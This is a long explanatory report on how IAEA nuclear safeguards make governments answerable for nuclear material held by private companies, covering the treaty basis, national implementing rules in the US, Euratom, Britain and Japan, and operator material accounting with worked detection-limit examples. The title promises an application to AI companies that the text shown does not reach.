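# State accounting for privately held nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and its application to AI companies

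## Why governments answer for nuclear material held by private companies

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks, inspections and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They cover uranium, plutonium and thorium in civilian power stations, research reactors, and the plants that enrich uranium and make it into fuel. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. Its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and checked more than 24,000 seals that year, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

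In many countries private companies hold much of the nuclear material, but their governments answer to the IAEA for it. The government signs the safeguards agreement, sends the accounts to the agency and bears the consequences if they are wrong. Proposals for international control of artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as a model, and private companies own most of the advanced chips and models that such control would cover. It therefore matters to these proposals how the nuclear system, which is an arrangement between governments, applies to private companies.

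### One shipment, four parties

Suppose a private company makes reactor fuel in a state without nuclear weapons, and on 3 March it receives a steel cylinder of low-enriched uranium from a foreign supplier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need a share of 3 to 5 per cent. As the operator, the company runs the plant and keeps the records. Its staff weigh the cylinder and record the batch, uranium content, date and origin of the material. An operator has to keep such records anyway, for economic and safety reasons, as the IAEA noted in *Ready for negotiation* (1971).

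The operator sends its figures to the state authority, the government body that runs the national accounts of nuclear material. For licensed companies in the United States, that body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The state authority then reports the delivery to the IAEA. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets a deadline of 30 days from the end of the month, so the state must send its report on the March cylinder by 30 April.

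An IAEA inspector, whose assignment to the country the government has approved in advance, then compares the state's report with the company's records. The inspector may also measure the uranium independently, obtain a sample or, where the detailed arrangements allow it, attach a seal. If the numbers disagree, the IAEA asks the state to explain them, and the state authority asks the company. Twice a year, the IAEA also sends the state its own book figures for each material balance area, a zone for which the stock and every transfer in or out can be determined.

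When the cylinder is exported, responsibility for it also passes from one government to the other. Once the importing state has assumed responsibility, the IAEA ends safeguards on that material in the exporting state and records the transfer, regardless of what the two companies agreed about price or title.

### The treaty and the three kinds of agreement

The government's duty starts with Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970. Each state without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material means natural or depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. The duty covers activities within the state's territory, under its jurisdiction,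 or under its control anywhere. It applies whether a private company or the government owns the reactor or the fuel.

The treaty alone does not give inspectors access to sites. The IAEA secretariat's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) explains that the IAEA cannot apply safeguards inside a state without that state's consent, and that joining the IAEA does not count as consent. The state consents in a separate safeguards agreement, of which there are three kinds.

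A comprehensive safeguards agreement follows INFCIRC/153 and covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state without nuclear weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires this kind of agreement, and most states have one.

An item-specific agreement covers only the plants, materials or equipment that it lists, often because a foreign supplier made safeguards a condition of sale. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards under such agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan. These agreements can leave large facilities uncovered. In 1989 the IAEA had a 5-megawatt Israeli research reactor and some American heavy water under safeguards, but not the 26-megawatt reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre. However, the state may not use the listed items for any military purpose, whereas a comprehensive agreement leaves room for naval propulsion. Even where an agreement covers a single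 plant, the 1968 rules reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) make the state responsible for arranging for records to be kept and sending in reports.

Voluntary offer agreements exist because Article III does not require the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. Each state has listed civilian facilities where it lets the IAEA apply them. The United States made its offer in 1967 in response to complaints that inspections would burden only other countries' industries.

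### What the state promises and what the IAEA checks

Five of the 116 paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 set out most of the bargain. Paragraph 1 turns the Article III promise into an undertaking to the IAEA. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material in question. The word "all" became more important after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency's work, affirmed in February 1992 that the IAEA must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. A government therefore answers even for material that a company has never told it about.

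Under paragraph 7, the state must set up and maintain a national system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, which specialists call the SSAC. The IAEA then verifies the "findings of the State's system", and its verification must include "independent measurements and observations". But paragraph 31 also requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid needlessly duplicating its work. The IAEA's role is like that of a financial auditor, who tests the books a firm keeps and counts some of the stock in person. Because the IAEA is testing the state's figures, it cannot establish that they are true just by checking that the state's own documents agree.

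Paragraph 28 sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's figures are 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Fischer, a former IAEA official who wrote a history of the agency, notes that the definition allows for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing. This helps explain why the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

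"Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA assumes about one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A common type of cylinder, like the one of 3 March, holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, which at 5 per cent enrichment contains some 75 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. A report sent eight weeks after delivery is well within the year for low-enriched uranium. It would come too late for separated plutonium, so the IAEA inspects plants that handle plutonium far more often.

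Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", which matters for private industry because the IAEA does not have to show that anyone was building a bomb, or find out whether an executive sold the material or a technician stole it. If 8 kg of plutonium has left a company's store and nobody can account for it, the state has to answer to the IAEA.

A company that holds nuclear material is not a party to the safeguards agreement, which binds the state and the IAEA. Only they can take a dispute over its meaning to arbitration. The finance clause of the IAEA's model agreement does cover private firms, among the "persons under [the state's] jurisdiction" whose extraordinary expenses the IAEA will reimburse if it asked for the extra work and agreed beforehand to pay. If the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted, it deals with the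 government, and it can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The company owes its duties to keep records and admit inspectors to its own government under domestic law and, in the European Union, also to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which operates a common accounting system for its members. A government may delegate much of the work to companies, but it "always remains the entity responsible to the Agency", according to the IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*.

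### Who owns the uranium

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and operate reactors under licence, but the government still owned the enriched uranium that fuelled them and leased it to the companies. Congress ended this monopoly on ownership in 1964 with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which allowed utilities to buy enriched uranium.

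Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community formally owns the special fissile material (plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233) in its members' civilian industries, but the company that lawfully holds the material has the right to use and consume it. A West German utility in the late 1960s therefore ran its reactor on fuel that belonged to the Community, while an American utility could own its fuel.

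This contrast makes no difference for safeguards, because the duty follows territory, jurisdiction and control. If a Korean utility stores its own uranium at a plant in Japan, Japan answers for it. The rule makes sense because if the duty followed ownership, a government could escape it by selling the material to a company or a foreigner.

### How the negotiators settled on "findings"

None of this settled how far foreign inspectors should go in checking a private plant, the question that states with large civilian industries cared about most. Japan first asked for equality with the nuclear-armed states. After strong American resistance in 1969, it asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, according to declassified diplomatic papers reported by The Japan Times (2012). The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) shows that by June 1970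 Australian officials understood Japan to want inspection to consist of verifying the safeguards system of a state or group of states. They thought Australia should back the idea.

The committee was open to every IAEA member, and nearly 50 states took part in its 82 meetings, which ended in March 1971. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe pressed for extensive rights of access. Japan, by Fischer's account, first proposed that the IAEA verify only "the implementation of the control of nuclear materials by the State". That wording would have allowed inspectors to confirm that a control system was running and then accept its numbers without checking them, whereas verifying "findings" means testing the numbers themselves.

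Japan lost that point, and both Japan and the Euratom states accepted the independent measurements that the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on. In exchange, the industrial states won substantial concessions. Safeguards would apply to nuclear material rather than to plant and equipment, routine inspections would be limited to agreed strategic points, and the IAEA would take account of how well each state's own accounting system worked.

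Governments stand between companies and IAEA inspectors partly because of sovereignty, but also in large part because of concerns about budgets and trade secrets. Several negotiators explained soon after the negotiations why they wanted a national system. West Germany's Ungerer stressed in *Safeguards* (1971) that it would lower the agency's costs and narrow the gap between Euratom members and everyone else. The American negotiator, Myron Kratzer, thought it impractical for the IAEA to run the basic accounts itself, because it lacked the resources and the work would have meant more intrusion into plants than anyone wanted. Ryukichi Imai, who worked for the Japan Atomic Power Company and attended many of the sessions, wanted normal industrial activity and proprietary information left undisturbed.

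The argument continued in Euratom's negotiations with the IAEA. Euratom's ministers told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards and the IAEA only make spot checks on Euratom. The IAEA refused because the treaty provided no basis for this. Under the agreement they signed in 1973, both apply safeguards at the same plants, but Euratom's inspectors spend more days there. Japan obtained similar terms on condition that it build a national system as technically effective and functionally independent as Euratom's. IAEA negotiators maintained that the reasons for these arrangements were purely technical. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty without the special terms. That seems right, since both had refused to ratify until they knew what their agreements would require.

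The compromise concentrated on declared material at known plants. As a result, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020), most inspection effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, even as those countries looked less and less likely to build a bomb.

### The two aims of a state system

A government has its own reasons to keep these accounts. Experts whom the IAEA convened in Tokyo in 1973 defined the aim of a state system as countering diversion "by operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". These could be dishonest companies, employees who steal material or gangs from outside the facility. The system is also meant to supply the accounts that the IAEA uses to check whether the state itself has diverted material.

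The same accounting records must serve both the state and the IAEA, but the two need not examine them in the same detail. The IAEA expected state systems to take inventory more often than its own inspectors would, and to look for smaller losses. A missing kilogram of plutonium is well below a significant quantity, but a government would still want to know who has it. The IAEA advised against setting thresholds for detecting losses below about twice the expected measurement uncertainty, because smaller losses are hard to distinguish from measurement error.

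The aims are compatible when the government is honest, because an honest government wants to catch a cheating company at least as much as the IAEA does. They conflict when the government and the company cheat together. The company can supply false figures and the state authority can approve them, so that every report to the IAEA matches the plant's records. That possibility is the best argument for the independent measurements that Japan and Euratom were reluctant to accept.

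## How national law turns a treaty promise into duties on companies

IAEA inspectors can measure uranium at a private plant only if the company lets them in, but the safeguards agreement places its duties on the state. Under paragraph 51 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 template, for example, the state "shall arrange that records are kept", and the state decides how to make a private firm keep them. Governments do this in different ways, but each needs a chain of legal documents that starts with the agreement and ends with rules for an individual plant.

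### From the agreement to one plant

The agreement uses the same wording for a small research reactor and a factory that turns hundreds of tonnes of uranium a year into fuel, so it is too general to run a plant by. Paragraph 39 therefore requires the state and the IAEA to write subsidiary arrangements, which set out in detail how the agreement's procedures apply. The two sides should try to bring these into force within 90 days of the agreement taking effect, and they can change them later without amending the agreement.

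The facility attachment is the part of the subsidiary arrangements that covers a single plant. It is based on design information, which describes the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how the operator measures and counts that material. The IAEA uses this information to set the boundaries of the material balance areas and choose the measurement points used for accounting. It also decides from this information when physical inventories take place, which records it needs, and where cameras and seals should go.

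These choices affect a company's daily work. The fuel company that received a cylinder on 3 March has a cylinder store and a production line. If the attachment treats them as one material balance area, moving uranium between them changes nothing in the accounts for the IAEA. If it treats them as two, the company has to record and report every such move as a transfer. But the attachment is an agreement between the state and the IAEA, and the company has no duties under it until national law makes it binding.

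### Writing the attachment into an American licence

The American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), usually called Part 75. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued them under the Atomic Energy Act, which already gave it power over companies that hold nuclear material. Because the United States has a voluntary offer agreement, the IAEA chooses plants from a list, and a company's main duties begin when the NRC notifies it in writing that its facility is now subject to IAEA safeguards. The notice holds until the NRC ends it in writing.

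The company then fills in the IAEA's Design Information Questionnaire and sends it to the NRC. In it, the company may propose a separate material balance area around a process step it considers commercially sensitive. While the United States and the IAEA negotiate the facility attachment, the NRC must give the company a "reasonable opportunity to participate" and to comment on the text before the government agrees to it, but the company has no veto.

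Once the attachment is settled, the NRC amends the company's licence, sometimes just by referring to the attachment. The amended licence specifies the material balance areas, the size of loss that the company must report immediately, and what it must do when an inspector asks for help. It also lists the kinds of change to the plant that the company must announce in advance, normally at least 180 days before work starts. If the company does not agree to the amendment, the NRC imposes it by order. The system probably could not work otherwise, since a government cannot promise the IAEA something that any one licensee could refuse.

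Putting the terms in the licence also lets the NRC enforce them. A company that breaks a licence condition can face a civil penalty, and the NRC can ask a court to order payment. A company can therefore be fined for breaching a loss limit that American and IAEA officials negotiated, even though it never signed the document. The NRC can also seek an injunction, order the company to comply, or suspend or revoke its licence. Most of the working rules in Part 75 also carry criminal sanctions under the Atomic Energy Act for wilful violation or conspiracy to violate them.

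Some companies are licensed by one of the American states that have taken over part of the NRC's licensing work. The NRC can still take enforcement action against these companies, but it can revoke only the licences it issued.

Companies bear most of the cost. The IAEA pays only for extra measurements or samples that an inspector requests and for extraordinary expenses that it has agreed to repay. The NRC tells the company which items qualify and how to document the request. The company pays for its routine records and reports, which are a modest burden for a large firm. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* cites an NRC estimate that ten respondents spend a total of 3,234 hours a year on them, or about 320 hours each.

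The NRC can exempt a company from Part 75 only if the exemption is consistent with the safeguards agreements. In practice, the agreements also limit how the NRC can revise Part 75, which is on its list of regulations under revision in 2026. A revision could change what companies must do, but the United States would still have to meet its obligations to the IAEA.

### Euratom, Britain and Japan

Euratom binds companies directly rather than through a licence. Its current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced a 2005 regulation. It covers "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates a nuclear installation, and it is "directly applicable in all Member States". A German or Spanish fuel company therefore owes its duties to the Commission, the European Union's executive, even if its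 national parliament has passed no safeguards law. If a foreign company controls the plant, the plant's local management must carry out the duties.

National governments in the European Union, not the Commission, license nuclear plants. The Commission sets rules for a single plant by adopting "particular safeguard provisions" in a decision addressed to the operator. These cover much the same subjects as an American licence amendment: material balance areas, measurement points, record-keeping, inventories, and cameras and seals. The Commission must first consult closely with the operator and the member state. It reimburses the operator for special services only under an agreement signed before the work begins, and the operator may not profit from them.

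The regulation ties its deadlines to the national licensing timetable, although the duties themselves are not part of any licence. A company planning a large new installation must give the Commission basic information about the owner, site, purpose and capacity by the time it first applies for a construction licence. The full technical declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Newcleo, a private reactor developer based in France, has already submitted the design of its small lead-cooled reactor under the new rules, according to Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment*.

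A single regulation for so many countries has the drawback of changing slowly. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 rules had gradually become less effective, mainly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed (European Commission, 2025). The Commission proposed a replacement in 2023, and it took effect in July 2025. Operators will not have to use some of the new reporting forms until October 2028.

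When Britain left Euratom, it had to write its own safeguards rules. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) kept the Euratom term "particular safeguard provisions" but gave the power to impose them to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British state authority. An operator must comply from the day it receives ONR's written notice, or from a later date that ONR sets. ONR can use these provisions to make a company meet the requirements of a facility attachment that ONR has agreed with the IAEA.

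For more than five years, however, an operator that ignored such a notice committed no offence. Because national law lacked one clause, Britain had to answer to the IAEA for what the operator did but could not prosecute the operator for disobeying the notice. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) calls this an oversight and explains that a legal duty needs a sanction. Some operators objected to making disobedience an offence, and the government replied that ONR would prosecute only as the last of several steps. According to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026), the amended regulations came into effect in July 2026. They also let ONR amend or withdraw the provisions for a plant, which it could not do before.

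The British amendments also show how much discretion a government has when it turns international duties into national ones. The government first proposed that operators report design changes within 15 days instead of 30. Operators complained, and it settled on 23 days, which still leaves ONR a working week to check the information before Britain's own 30-day deadline to the IAEA. Britain also now requires operators to keep records for 30 years, while the minimum under INFCIRC/153 is five. Operators pay ONR for some of its safeguards work, including any changes to their plant's particular provisions.

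According to the UK government, the main addition to what Euratom had required of British companies was an accountancy and control plan. The operator describes its own system of accounts in the plan and sends it to ONR at least 200 days before a new plant receives nuclear material. ONR may approve all or part of the plan. The operator must follow all of it and needs ONR's consent to change the approved parts. It can change the rest at any time as long as it sends ONR a copy, so the unapproved parts bind the company rather weakly.

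In Japan, each operator that uses "international controlled material" writes its own accounting rules, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority must approve them before the operator starts using the material. The legal basis is the *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957, as amended; Japanese Law Translation), a reactor law older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Act's definition of international controlled material includes material and equipment under safeguards through Japan's agreement with the IAEA, which came into force in December 1977, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC). Because the definition refers to the agreement, whatever comes under safeguards also comes under the domestic law.

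Letting the operator write the first draft makes sense, because its engineers know where uranium collects in the pipes and which scales drift. The authority then needs enough expertise to notice what the draft leaves out. The American and Euratom systems also depend on the operator's knowledge, since their rules for each plant start from the operator's description of it.

### Companies that hold no nuclear material

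All these arrangements mainly concern firms that hold uranium, plutonium or thorium, or plan to. Euratom also requires brokers who arrange supply contracts to keep records for at least five years after the contract expires. But a country's ability to make bomb material also depends on companies that never handle nuclear material. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and the workshop that makes its rotor works with metal or carbon fibre. The workshop has no material balance area and no nuclear inventory, so its government has nothing to account for there under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

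The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement between a state and the IAEA, covers such companies. The state must tell the IAEA about manufacturing related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making enrichment components, zirconium tubes, heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite and reactor control rods. It must also report certain research, uranium mines, and imports and exports of specified equipment. Inspectors can then ask to visit these locations.

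Equipment manufacturers report much less detail than fuel companies. Under Part 75, a fuel company records enriched uranium and plutonium in grams, batch by batch, while a manufacturer describes the scale of its operations and updates that description once a year. Reports on exported equipment include quantities, but the manufacturer does not have to keep a running balance of the parts it has made, sold and scrapped. An inspector can therefore check whether a declared workshop looks roughly as busy as its report suggests, but cannot show that a particular rotor is missing.

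These locations have no facility attachment either, unless they are inside a plant that the IAEA has selected for safeguards. A government therefore needs general rules that apply to every company of a given type. The United States took more than ten years after signing its Additional Protocol in June 1998 to put such rules in place. The Senate consented to ratification in March 2004, and in 2006 Congress passed an implementing act that made the president responsible for carrying it out. An executive order assigned the NRC its own licensees and most of those licensed by the American states, and gave the Department of Commerce other commercial activities (NRC, 2008). Commerce published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* in October 2008, and the NRC's rules took effect that December.

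The new act was necessary because the NRC's powers cover nuclear material and nuclear plants, and a company that makes centrifuge parts may have neither. The NRC's task was much simpler for companies that already had licences. For example, it added a paragraph to the standard licence terms for users of radioactive by-products, requiring them to report relevant activities and let the IAEA verify the information. The Commerce rules had to base the duty to report on the activity itself. Anyone engaged in a listed activity on 31 October 2008 had to file a first report by 1 December, according to CustomsMobile's *Reporting requirements*, which reproduces the regulation.

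The penalties also have a different legal basis. The criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act do not cover the parts of Part 75 that implement the Additional Protocol, and Congress put separate penalties in the 2006 act. In the European Union, operators are responsible for the accuracy of their site descriptions, but the member state is responsible for buildings on the site that involve no nuclear material.

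### What a licence adds

The law can impose these duties without relying on a licence. Euratom binds operators by regulation, and the US Commerce Department binds manufacturers by rule. Britain's duties apply to all holders of civil nuclear material, according to ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2024*, and some of the smaller holders have no nuclear site licence.

But a licence makes the job easier, mainly because a company that needs one has to identify itself before it starts, when it has the strongest reason to cooperate and the authority can still influence the plant's design. The company also accepts from the outset that the authority may change the terms. When the IAEA selects an American plant years after it opened, the NRC can therefore amend the existing licence without asking Congress for a new law.

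The Commerce Department has no such starting point with a manufacturer. It publishes handbooks that list the activities covered and relies largely on companies to recognise that the list applies to them. An NRC licensee must notify the NRC before it begins an activity that may fall under the main safeguards agreement, and within 30 days of beginning one that falls under the Additional Protocol. But companies that report to Commerce do so by 31 January for the previous year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol*. A workshop that starts making centrifuge rotors in February can therefore operate for almost a year before its first report is due.

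## How an operator accounts for its nuclear material

A licence can require a fuel company to know how much uranium it holds, but the company cannot measure the total while the plant is running, because much of the uranium is powder in hoppers, dust in filters or liquid in pipes. It therefore takes the figure from its last full stocktaking, adds everything that has come in since and subtracts everything that has gone out. About once a year it measures what is there and compares the two figures. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders or liquids, it is almost never zero, so the company and the inspectors have to decide how large a difference is too large.

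Under INFCIRC/153, this accounting is the IAEA's "safeguards measure of fundamental importance", and seals and cameras complement it.

### Areas, measurement points and batches

The cylinder that the fuel company received on 3 March contains uranium hexafluoride. The company converts it into uranium dioxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, loads the pellets into metal rods and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies for reactors. For accounting, the plant consists of one or more material balance areas, which are zones where the company can determine how much nuclear material is present and how much moves in or out.

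Small areas help to locate a loss. If the pellet shop's balance is off and the powder store's is not, the search can begin in the pellet shop. But every extra boundary creates more transfers to measure. The IAEA can merge several areas into one, and an operator can divide areas further for its own use. The operator of the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, which separated plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, divided the three official areas into smaller ones to trace the causes of missing material, according to *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process* (Kato, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023).

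Key measurement points are the places where nuclear material is in a form the company can measure. At the fuel plant, they include the scale for incoming cylinders, the stores, the exit for finished assemblies and the station that checks waste drums. The company does not have to measure the uranium at every machine in between.

The company keeps its accounts in batches. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a batch as a portion of material whose composition and quantity come from a single set of specifications or measurements. One cylinder can be a batch, and so can forty drums of powder from the same blend. To find the contents of the March cylinder, the staff weigh it and subtract the weight of the steel, which leaves 2,220 kg of uranium hexafluoride. Uranium makes up 67.6 per cent of that compound by weight, so the cylinder holds about 1,500 kg of uranium. A laboratory finds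 that 5 per cent of the uranium in a sample is uranium-235, so the cylinder holds about 75 kg of uranium-235. The company records the result in grams, but the figure is not accurate to the gram because the weighing, sampling and laboratory analysis all introduce small errors.

### The ledger and the papers behind it

The company enters every change in stock in a general ledger, the core of its accounting records. It can use the ledger at any time to calculate the book inventory, which is the amount of material that should be present. Most entries are receipts and shipments. Others cover measured waste that the company has disposed of, material that has turned into other elements or isotopes through nuclear reactions or decay, and losses through accident or theft. A separate entry covers "retained waste", which contains nuclear material that the company cannot currently recover. This waste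 stays on the site and under safeguards but is no longer counted in the area's inventory.

The operating records show where the ledger's figures come from. They include calibrations of scales and tanks, estimates of measurement error, and the steps staff took during a stocktaking or to find the cause of an accidental loss. The company also keeps supporting documents such as shipping papers, weighing slips and laboratory results. An inspector who doubts an entry for 12 kg of uranium in a waste drum can trace it to the drum's weighing slip and then to the last calibration of the scale. If the staff find that they misread the scale, they enter a correction that identifies the original entry.

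For each batch, the company must also report whether it measured the material itself or relied on an earlier figure. But a company that weighs the uranium in a cylinder and accepts the supplier's figure for enrichment still reports the batch as "measured".

Where the company does make its own measurement, the result rarely matches the supplier's exactly. If the supplier's papers list 75.2 kg of uranium-235 and the company measures 75.0 kg, it records a shipper/receiver difference of 0.2 kg. One such difference means little, but if 500 cylinders in a row are each 0.2 kg short, either 100 kg is missing or one of the two firms has a measurement problem.

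Customers cared about such differences before international inspectors did. At West Valley, a commercial reprocessing plant in New York State, the operator gave each customer a report on the material at the end of a processing run, and they used it to settle the bill. Utilities usually sent an independent agent to watch the important measurements, and some agents had samples analysed at their own laboratories. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the IAEA's methods for inspecting reprocessing plants to these commercial checks. The agency first inspected the plant in 1969.

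### Taking stock and closing the balance

Before a physical inventory, the operator tries to move as much material as possible out of pipes and machines and into containers or tanks that it can measure. Its staff then list every item and batch, and the IAEA checks the list against what is in the plant. At Tokai the operator took an inventory within 14 months of the last one. It can then close the balance:

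material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Receipts" here covers every increase in the area's stock, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including measured waste. Suppose the fuel plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium-235. It receives 40,000 kg, equal to about 530 cylinders like the one of 3 March, and ships 39,600 kg. The book inventory is therefore 2,400 kg, but the staff find only 2,370 kg:

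2,000 + 40,000 − 39,600 − 2,370 = 30 kg

The company cannot account for 30 kg, or two-fifths of a significant quantity. A negative result would mean that the staff found more uranium than the ledger showed.

The 2007 balance for part of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan has the same form. The plant's private owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, started the year with 737 kg of plutonium in the part that runs from separation to storage. It separated another 1,880 kg, shipped none and ended the year with 2,612 kg, according to figures from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Waste and nuclear losses such as decay made up about 4 kg of the shortfall, and 1.3 kg was unaccounted for.

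The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares this work with financial accounting but warns of "vast differences". For example, a bookkeeper whose cash account is 30 dollars short knows that somebody made a mistake or took the money, but a 30 kg shortfall at a fuel plant may only reflect the limits of the plant's scales.

### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Nuclear power stations have a much easier task. Their fuel arrives in sealed assemblies, and staff can follow each one by its identification number from the fresh fuel store to the reactor core to the storage pool. The IAEA calls the area of such a plant an item area. Its material unaccounted for should be exactly zero, and any other result means there is an accounting mistake or a missing assembly.

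Inspectors can count the assemblies, but they must also check that nobody has replaced some of them with dummies. They do not have to test every one. The IAEA estimates the number to test as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to take. Suppose a store holds 60 fresh assemblies with 20 kg of uranium-235 each. A diverter would need four of them to obtain 75 kg. For a 5 per cent chance of missing all four dummies, the formula gives 60 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), or 32 assemblies after rounding up. The calculation assumes that the test always recognises a dummy.

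A weakness of item accounting is that it does not measure the plutonium that forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. The operator instead calculates the amount from the reactor's output and the fuel's history. The power station can therefore account for every assembly and still be several per cent wrong about the plutonium inside them.

At a bulk facility, such as a fuel factory or a reprocessing plant, staff measure powders and liquids, and some of the material sticks to the equipment. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported that in May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, called for the shutdown of a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai where 70 kg was unaccounted for. Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. According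 to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a spokesman said the operator had never expected so much plutonium to remain stuck in the production line. The plutonium had not left the plant, but until the operator recovered and measured it, nobody could tell from the accounts whether it was stuck in the equipment or had been stolen.

### How large a loss measurement error can hide

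Some errors are random, as when a scale reads slightly high for one cylinder and slightly low for the next. Over many measurements these largely cancel. If each of the 530 cylinders has an independent random error of 0.3 per cent, or about 0.23 kg of uranium-235, the typical error in the year's total is about 5 kg. But if the scale reads 0.3 per cent high every time, the company overstates its receipts by about 120 kg, and weighing more cylinders does not cancel the error.

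Such systematic errors can be hard to foresee. For the Rokkasho plant, Japanese engineers first built an exact copy of the tank for measuring dissolved fuel, to study how well it worked. During commissioning of the real tank, air bubbles still collected under sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorted the pressure readings used to calculate the volume. Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

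To judge a whole balance, the operator and the IAEA combine the errors of all the measurements into one standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to be from the true value. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets the expected standard error at 0.3 per cent of throughput for uranium fuel fabrication and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. For the fuel plant, which has a throughput of 40,000 kg, that is 120 kg. The missing 30 kg is a quarter of that, so it gives no reason to suspect a loss.

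Suppose the IAEA accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve, it must set the alarm limit at 1.645 standard errors, or about 197 kg. A plant that had lost nothing would then exceed the limit about once in 20 years. Measurement error can also make a loss look smaller than it is, so a real loss must exceed the limit by another 1.645 standard errors to have a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. The total is 3.29 standard errors, or 395 kg, which is more than five significant quantities.

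Allowing fewer false alarms makes a loss harder to detect. The IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. At that rate, the loss would have to reach about 480 kg.

The same calculation for plutonium gives a more worrying result. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *プルトニウム利用の透明性の確保について* (2005) put Rokkasho's expected output at just under 5 tonnes of plutonium a year in full operation. One per cent of 5 tonnes is 50 kg, and 3.29 times that is about 165 kg, or more than 20 significant quantities. Tokai was much smaller. It could process around 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 700 kg of plutonium at the plant's average yield. The table compares all three plants, assuming one material balance a year and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

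| Plant | Yearly throughput | Standard error | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched fuel plant | 40,000 kg uranium-235 | 120 kg | 395 kg | 15% |
| Reprocessing plant of Tokai's size | 700 kg plutonium | 7 kg | 23 kg | 31% |
| Reprocessing plant of Rokkasho's size | 5,000 kg plutonium | 50 kg | 165 kg | 7% |

At a plant of Rokkasho's size, then, an annual balance would be only slightly more likely to raise an alarm after the theft of 8 kg than after a year with no theft. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in a 1990 paper, published by the Nuclear Control Institute, that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting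 its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

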